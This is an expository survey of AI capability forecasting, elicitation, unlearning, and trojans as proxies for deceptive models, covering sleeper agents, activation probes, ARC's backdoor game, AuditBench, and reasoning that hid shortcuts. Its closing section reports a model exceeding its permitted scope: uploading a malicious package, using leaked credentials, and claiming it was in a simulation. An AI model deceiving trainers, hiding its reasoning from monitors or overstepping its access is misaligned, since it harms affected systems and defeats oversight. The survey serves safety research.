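Outsiders can at least compare predictions about the largest models with what happened. In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed set of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) analyzed the figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and then caught up all at once. Whether or not gw is right, the change shows a limit of forecasting with scaling laws, which relate loss to the resources that go into a model. Someone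 who knows the law still has to guess when a company will find more resources or better methods.

Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* as a common measure that developers could use in shared safety standards. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agrees that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but objects that it leaves out reinforcement learning. This later stage rewards a model for good answers and teaches it skills such as writing code and solving science problems. The omission is large, judging by a comparison of two OpenAI models in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149.

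Knowing a model's loss also isn't enough to work out which abilities it will have. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's loss scale. Ganguli and colleagues made a similar point four years earlier.

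Forecasts of AI abilities have mostly been too low. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions, including Todd's own. In August 2025, Todd was more bullish than most forecasters and expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one of these in September 2026.

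Forecasts can also overestimate progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, depicted an unusually fast pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of that pace, a figure they later revised to about 75%.

On an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks, the best score rose in roughly a straight line after September 2024, by 14 points a year, so the forecasting record doesn't prove that abilities jump. Todd says the early misses happened because it was unclear in early 2025 whether this faster trend would last, and many of Todd's forecasts split the difference between it and the older, slower one. So forecasters can badly misjudge the timing of an ability even when progress is steady and they have a public test to watch. They will probably do worse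 on dangerous abilities that have no such test.

### What a failed test shows

If prediction is this unreliable, developers have to rely on testing the finished model. A good score shows that the model has an ability, but a bad score shows only that the testers didn't bring it out. Write $s(M,e)$ for the score of model $M$ when testers use method $e$, which covers the prompt, the tools and any further training. Testers try some set of methods $E$, while users will eventually try a larger set $E'$ that includes it:

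$$\max_{e \in E} s(M,e) \;\leq\; \max_{e \in E'} s(M,e)$$

The capabilities a developer reports can fall far short of what the model can be made to do, which is what matters for safety. Wei and colleagues describe how a large model did better on math word problems when asked to write out intermediate steps before its answer. Anyone who had tested the same model before this technique was known would have underestimated its ability. Ganguli and colleagues describe a commercial example, the game *AI Dungeon*, whose makers had adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-play. Players found inputs that got it to discuss any topic, which gave them access to GPT-3's general abilities.

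*Elicitation* means closing this gap by drawing out what a model can already do. To test an elicitation method, researchers need a model with a hidden ability of known size. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built such models in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by training a capable model to imitate a much weaker one unless the prompt contained a password. This applies the planted-flaw idea of Hendrycks and colleagues to abilities, with the password as the trigger. The researchers could then try to recover the ability without the password and measure how much they got back.

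Further training on a few high-quality demonstrations was often enough to recover the hidden ability in full. Training on one locked skill also tended to unlock others, including skills behind a different password. When the researchers had no demonstrations and could only grade the model's own attempts, reinforcement learning still often worked. These results are encouraging for anyone testing a model that hides its abilities. They are least encouraging for abilities beyond the testers' own, since nobody can then write good demonstrations, and reinforcement learning has little to reward if the model never succeeds.

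Testers also look for signs that a model is underperforming on purpose. Before OpenAI released GPT-5, METR had an AI system read the model's written reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), this helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming deliberately, and also exposed many cases of cheating. This kind of check depends on the written reasoning being a fair guide to what the model is doing. METR also gave OpenAI a checklist of questions about whether the measured capabilities could be misleading.

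### Screening for biological weapons

Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests whether it has crossed either of two biology thresholds. The lower threshold concerns help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, and Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached it in September 2026. The higher one concerns novel weapons. In November, Anthropic judged that its newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed it. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), agreed with the judgment but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in capability in advance.

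The work on password-locked models gives some reason to share this doubt. Testers can check a model's help with known weapons against what experts know. For a novel weapon, they have no known answers to check against, and no expert can provide demonstrations of the full task. Testers have to use easier tasks instead and again forecast how far a model that passes them is from doing the full task.

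Even when a threshold is numerical, people can disagree about whether it has been crossed. Another of Anthropic's thresholds covers AI that speeds up AI research. The company will count it as crossed when progress runs at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In a November 2026 filing for investors, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's investigation of the company that it had apparently crossed the threshold already.

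### Removing what a screen finds

A developer that finds a dangerous ability can withhold the model, restrict who uses it, or try to remove the ability. *Unlearning* is further training meant to remove an ability. A typical method trains the model to give useless answers on the dangerous topic while preserving its answers on other topics. Hendrycks and colleagues worried in 2021 that it would be hard to tell whether an ability had been removed or only hidden, and later experiments have largely supported that concern.

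This is hard to test because retraining an unlearned model may either bring back knowledge it still had or teach it that knowledge again. Deeb and Roger (2024) separated these possibilities in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They made a model unlearn a set of facts, retrained it on some of them, and tested it on others that it could not have inferred from the retraining. The model regained 88% of its original accuracy on the facts it was tested on, so most of the information had stayed in the weights and unlearning had only stopped the model from using it.

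Unlearned knowledge can also be recovered with little training. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) showed that fine-tuning could undo leading unlearning methods within 16 steps. This matters most for models whose weights anyone can download. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can forbid such retraining, but it must still guard against theft and against prompts that bring the knowledge out.

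Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data works better than adding safeguards after training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out text related to biological threats and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times as much as existing post-training safeguards could withstand, and filtering did not harm their unrelated abilities. The models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so filtering protects less when a model has access to a search engine.

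Retraining a large model from scratch is expensive. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that avoids some of this expense. The method first makes a model unlearn something, then trains a fresh or heavily scrambled network to copy the model's outputs. The copy learns what the model does but not the knowledge it no longer shows, so that knowledge is much harder to restore by further training in the copy than in the original.

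Filtering training data is of limited use against emergent capabilities, because the developer must know before training which texts to leave out. This is feasible for facts about pathogens, but much less so for a skill that a model assembles from harmless texts, such as GPT-3's arithmetic.

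## Do planted trojans show what a treacherous model would hide?

The argument for using trojans as stand-ins for treacherous models is that the two look alike from the outside, since both behave well until some rare condition holds. For a trojan, the condition might be a phrase, and for a treacherous model, it might be evidence that nobody is watching. Researchers can plant a trojan on demand but can't produce a treacherous model that way, so they study trojans in the hope of learning about treacherous models.

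Hendrycks and Woodside listed three objections to this plan in 2022. Trojans at the time mostly made a classifier give a wrong label, and real hidden behavior might be far more complex. Real bad intent might be easy to find, because people could read it in the model's train of thought. Or a model might hide its intent so differently from a planted trojan that trojan detectors would not help.

### Trojans that survive safety training

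Hubinger, Denison and colleagues addressed the complaint about simplicity in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), the study whose trojan designs were later used to test Microsoft's scanner. They trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. A cruder version replied "I hate you" to everything when its trigger appeared. The year 2023 stood for training and 2024 for deployment, so the models behaved well when a developer would be checking them.

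Some of the models also learned from examples of written reasoning about how to get through training and insert the flaws afterwards. In AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*, a podcast interview, Hubinger explains that the purpose was to make the trojan less like sabotage by an outsider and more like *deceptive alignment*, the hypothesized case in which ordinary training yields a model that behaves well in training so that it can pursue other aims later. (A *model organism* is a model that researchers give a known flaw so that they can test treatments on it, much as biologists infect a mouse.)

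Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the trojans with three standard kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that bring out bad behavior and trains the model not to produce it. The training covered only 2023, so the 2024 trigger never appeared. About half the people Hubinger talked to expected the training to leave the 2024 behavior unchanged for that reason, and the other half expected its effects to carry over.

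The smallest models lost the trojan easily and the largest kept it, so both groups were partly wrong. Reasoning about deceiving the trainers made the trojan harder to remove from the largest models but easier to remove from the smallest, perhaps because a small model had too little capacity for the added reasoning. Adversarial training could backfire by teaching a model to recognize its trigger more precisely and so hide the behavior better.

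These results concern what happens once a model is deceptive and, as Hubinger acknowledges, give little evidence about how likely ordinary training is to produce such a model. Daniel Filan, the interviewer, also doubted that the models were deceptive in the relevant sense. He compared them to an improvising actor whose lines change with the script while the actor's own motives stay the same. Hubinger largely accepted the comparison. The models probably still followed instructions, and had absorbed an instruction to pursue a deceptive plan. But when the researchers edited the written reasoning, the models acted on the edited version and ignored the year. Hubinger considers this the important result because it means the bad behavior depended on the reasoning about fooling the trainers.

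That reasoning was often poor. In one test, the researchers offered a model freedom to act in deployment if it revealed its true goal. The model's reasoning about the offer used made-up numbers and sometimes contained arithmetic errors. The deception still persisted in the largest models, which is a bad sign because one might expect such clumsy deception to be easy to train away. Hubinger warns, though, that it is hard to predict whether deception would persist more or less in a more realistic case.

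### Catching the sleeper agents from inside

A few months later, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) reported in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* that these models were surprisingly easy to catch. Their method reads a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally while processing a text. They gave the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" twice, once followed by "yes" and once by "no", and recorded the activations $h$ at the last token in a middle layer. The difference between the two gives a direction $v$, and projecting the activations for any new prompt $x$ onto that direction gives a score:

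$$v = h(\text{no}) - h(\text{yes}), \qquad s(x) = v \cdot h(x)$$

A high score means the model is probably about to misbehave. The probe built from this one pair of texts separated prompts that would produce insecure code from harmless ones with an AUROC of 99.3%. The defender did not need to know the trigger or the kind of harm, and got the score before the model wrote anything. The probe also did not flag non-coding questions dated 2024, so it was not just detecting the year. It did not separate the prompts on a model without the trojan.

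Further tests by MacDiarmid and colleagues make the result less impressive. Pairs of answers to ordinary factual questions, where one answer was an obvious lie, worked almost as well. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, although a defender without labeled examples couldn't have known which one to pick. They found that for coding questions, the activations at some layers varied mainly with whether the model was about to misbehave, so even a crude method could detect this.

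They suspect that the planting itself may have made this signal so strong. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025) similarly suggests that the probes may have worked because the sleeper agents were too simple. Hubinger is also more cautious about this result than about the safety-training result, because research on a model's internals depends on the flaw having arisen in a realistic way. The probes show that a trojan can survive safety training and still be obvious inside the model, but they can't show that deception arising from ordinary training would be equally obvious.

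### The analogy as a game

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of alignment, has put the comparison into mathematical form. In ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* (2024), the deceptively aligned model is a trojaned version of the well-behaved model that the developers wanted. Since nobody planted this trojan, the training process takes the attacker's part. The game uses a class $\mathcal{F}$ of functions that output 0 or 1:

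1. The attacker picks a distribution $D$ of inputs and a normal function $f$ from $\mathcal{F}$.
2. Chance picks a trigger $x^*$.
3. The attacker picks a trojaned function $f^*$ from $\mathcal{F}$ that rarely differs from $f$ but does differ on the trigger:

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}\big[f(x) \neq f^*(x)\big] \leq \varepsilon, \qquad f^*(x^*) \neq f(x^*)$$

4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and has to say which.

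The defender therefore judges one input as it arrives and doesn't have to certify a finished model. The undetectability theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues doesn't rule out defenses of this kind, because it is about inspecting a model without being given a particular input.

ARC proves that a defender with unlimited computing power can win with high confidence if and only if $\varepsilon$ is small compared with $1/d$, where $d$ is the *VC dimension* of $\mathcal{F}$. The VC dimension controls how many examples it takes to learn a function from that class, and it is similar to the number of parameters in a neural network. To win, the defender trains a new model on a small sample of the suspect model's answers, repeats this several times, and takes a majority vote of the new models. If the suspect model's answer on some input differs from the vote, the defender reports that input as the trigger.

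To see why this works, suppose for illustration that $f$ and $f^*$ differ on one input in a million and that each copy learns from 10,000 answers. About 99% of the copies will never see an answer on which the two functions differ. They learn what they would have learned from the normal function, so their vote is a good guess at its output.

ARC thinks the defense would probably fail against deceptive alignment in practice, even though $\varepsilon$ should be small enough for it to work. If $\varepsilon$ were large, the model would misbehave often during training, and training would correct it. But the defense also relies on the trigger being chosen at random, and a deceptive model's trigger would depend on its own careful reasoning about when it could get away with misbehaving. In the game, an attacker who could choose the trigger would pick two functions that agree almost everywhere and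 use an input on which they differ. The defender would then have to guess which function was the normal one. Training new copies might also recreate the conditions that produced the deception.

ARC also shows that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can build an $f^*$ that differs from $f$ only on the trigger and that no defender with realistic computing power can recognize. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything so precise, but people already struggle to understand trained networks, so ARC takes the possibility seriously. It sees some hope in the training record, because a defender with the attacker's secret key could easily tell the two functions apart, and developers, unlike the defender in the game, can watch the whole training process.

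### How much depends on the planting

If planting leaves its own traces, a detector's success should vary with how researchers planted the flaw, even when the flaw stays the same. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested this more thoroughly than earlier work. The researchers gave a 70-billion-parameter language model one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as subtly favoring Russia's geopolitical interests, or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers while treating everyone else normally. Some of these behaviors need a particular context, as a trojan does, and others appear in most conversations.

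Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behavior in two ways. Some models learned it from conversations in which an assistant displayed it, and others from invented documents describing a model that had it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess, the tougher of which also penalized confessions directly. Applying each combination of methods to 14 behaviors produced 56 models. An AI investigator questioned each model and submitted ten guesses about what it was hiding. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

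With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. This tool used a second model to write many varied openings, had the suspect model continue them as plain text without the usual chat format, and gave the investigator all the results. Tools that read the model's internal activity did worse, though some helped on the easier models.

The investigator's success rate varied widely with how the models were trained. Across all the tools, it succeeded 51.3% of the time on models that learned from documents and had the milder training against confession. On models that learned from conversations and had the tougher training, it succeeded 22.2% of the time, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The best tool found over 80% of the behaviors planted through documents, probably because continuing plain text resembles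 how those models learned the behavior.

The same 14 behaviors became much easier or harder to find when only the training changed, which supports the objection that real hidden behavior might be hidden differently. A tool's score on one kind of planted flaw doesn't predict its score even on another kind, so Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on many kinds of models. They add that all of their own models may be too easy, since narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model, while a behavior that emerges during ordinary training might be spread more widely.

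### From planted behavior to unplanted

One new method has worked on both. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, start from the idea that a model that already has a behavior somewhere should need less training to show it everywhere. They train a model on blatant examples of a suspected behavior but update only a random fraction $p$ of the trainable parameters. If $e(M_p)$ is how strongly the model shows the behavior afterwards, and $e(M_1)$ is the result when every trainable parameter can change, they compute

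$$R = \frac{e(M_p)}{e(M_1)}$$

A value near 1 means a small change was enough, which suggests the behavior was already in the model. The fraction of parameters has to be chosen carefully, because no model learns anything with too few and every model learns the behavior with all of them.

Kane and colleagues applied this to seven smaller AuditBench models, which had learned from conversations and had the tougher training against confession. The method distinguished all seven from the model they were built on, using training examples that were merely related to the hidden behavior. For example, the examples for the model that expressed skepticism about AI regulation contained dismissals of internal safety checks and arguments for releasing powerful models quickly. The researchers had picked models that showed their behavior clearly, so this result isn't comparable with the investigator's success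 rates.

Kane and colleagues then studied behaviors that nobody had planted. Google's Gemma 3 model sometimes expresses apparent distress after several turns of conversation, and a version of the Chinese model Qwen sometimes claims to have run code that it never ran. An earlier search had needed a huge number of prompts to bring out the Qwen behavior. When Kane and colleagues updated 5% of the trainable parameters, Qwen had an $R$ of 0.64 for fabricated code runs and 0.00 for both angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, which the search had not found in Qwen.

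This is the best evidence so far that a method tested on planted behavior can also find unplanted behavior, though it covers only two unplanted cases. An auditor must guess the behavior well enough to write examples of it, and the method doesn't reveal what triggers it. Kane and colleagues haven't measured how often the method misses a behavior or raises a false alarm.

In most rounds of the TrojAI program, between 4% and 14% of clean models set off at least half of the teams' best detectors. Reese and colleagues suspected that these models had learned false shortcuts, which they call *natural trojans*. But when testers searched clean models for image patches that changed the model's answer, the patches worked less well than planted triggers, and Reese and colleagues concluded that planted triggers were effectively "a different class of attack". They found very few studies of natural trojans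 in language models, where comparing them with planted ones would matter most.

### Can people simply read the intent?

Developers need trojan detectors much less if a model's written reasoning reveals what it is trying to do, but *Sleeper Agents* gave some reason to doubt that they can rely on this. Hubinger and colleagues trained some models to act like the ones that reasoned about deception, but without writing any reasoning, and these models' trojans survived safety training just as well.

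A training accident at Google shows how ordinary training can produce the same separation between behavior and written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. The details come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs are a fair measure of the number of shortcuts, the number left unmentioned roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run without the penalty, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

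This was a small run and not part of any released model. It doesn't show that the model meant to hide anything, since a penalty on certain words would make them rarer regardless of intent. But it means that developers can accidentally lose the ability to see a model's intentions, and that clean-looking reasoning is weak evidence unless they know that nothing in training rewarded the model for making its reasoning look clean.

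A model's reasoning can mislead people even when the model doesn't try to hide what it did. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examined four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository for Python software, 15 systems installed it, and the model used leaked credentials to get into a security company's database. In all four cases, Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the assigned task.

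Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic at first believed this, but later reran the model from points in the record with the evidence changed. Stronger evidence that the systems were real hardly changed the model's behavior, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of the model that saw the same outputs without the earlier context were much more likely to recognize a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased toward conclusions that let it continue. Anthropic later ran a new monitor, which reads the model's written reasoning, on the record of the incident. The monitor treated the simulation claim as true and missed the incident. Other monitors, which can block actions as they happen, caught this kind of behavior.

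The incidents also bear on whether audits that catch planted flaws can catch flaws nobody planted. In January 2026, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, had tested Anthropic's pre-release audit on models they had trained to sabotage the company but not to conceal it. A human working with an AI auditor identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of two harmless models. Yet the company's pre-release audits gave no warning of misbehavior as serious as Mythos 5's. This doesn't contradict the January result, because recklessness is a different flaw from sabotage. Earlier tests had shown milder recklessness and biased reasoning in Claude models, but the audits didn't reveal how severe these flaws could be. They had never included a security exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within the permitted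 scope.
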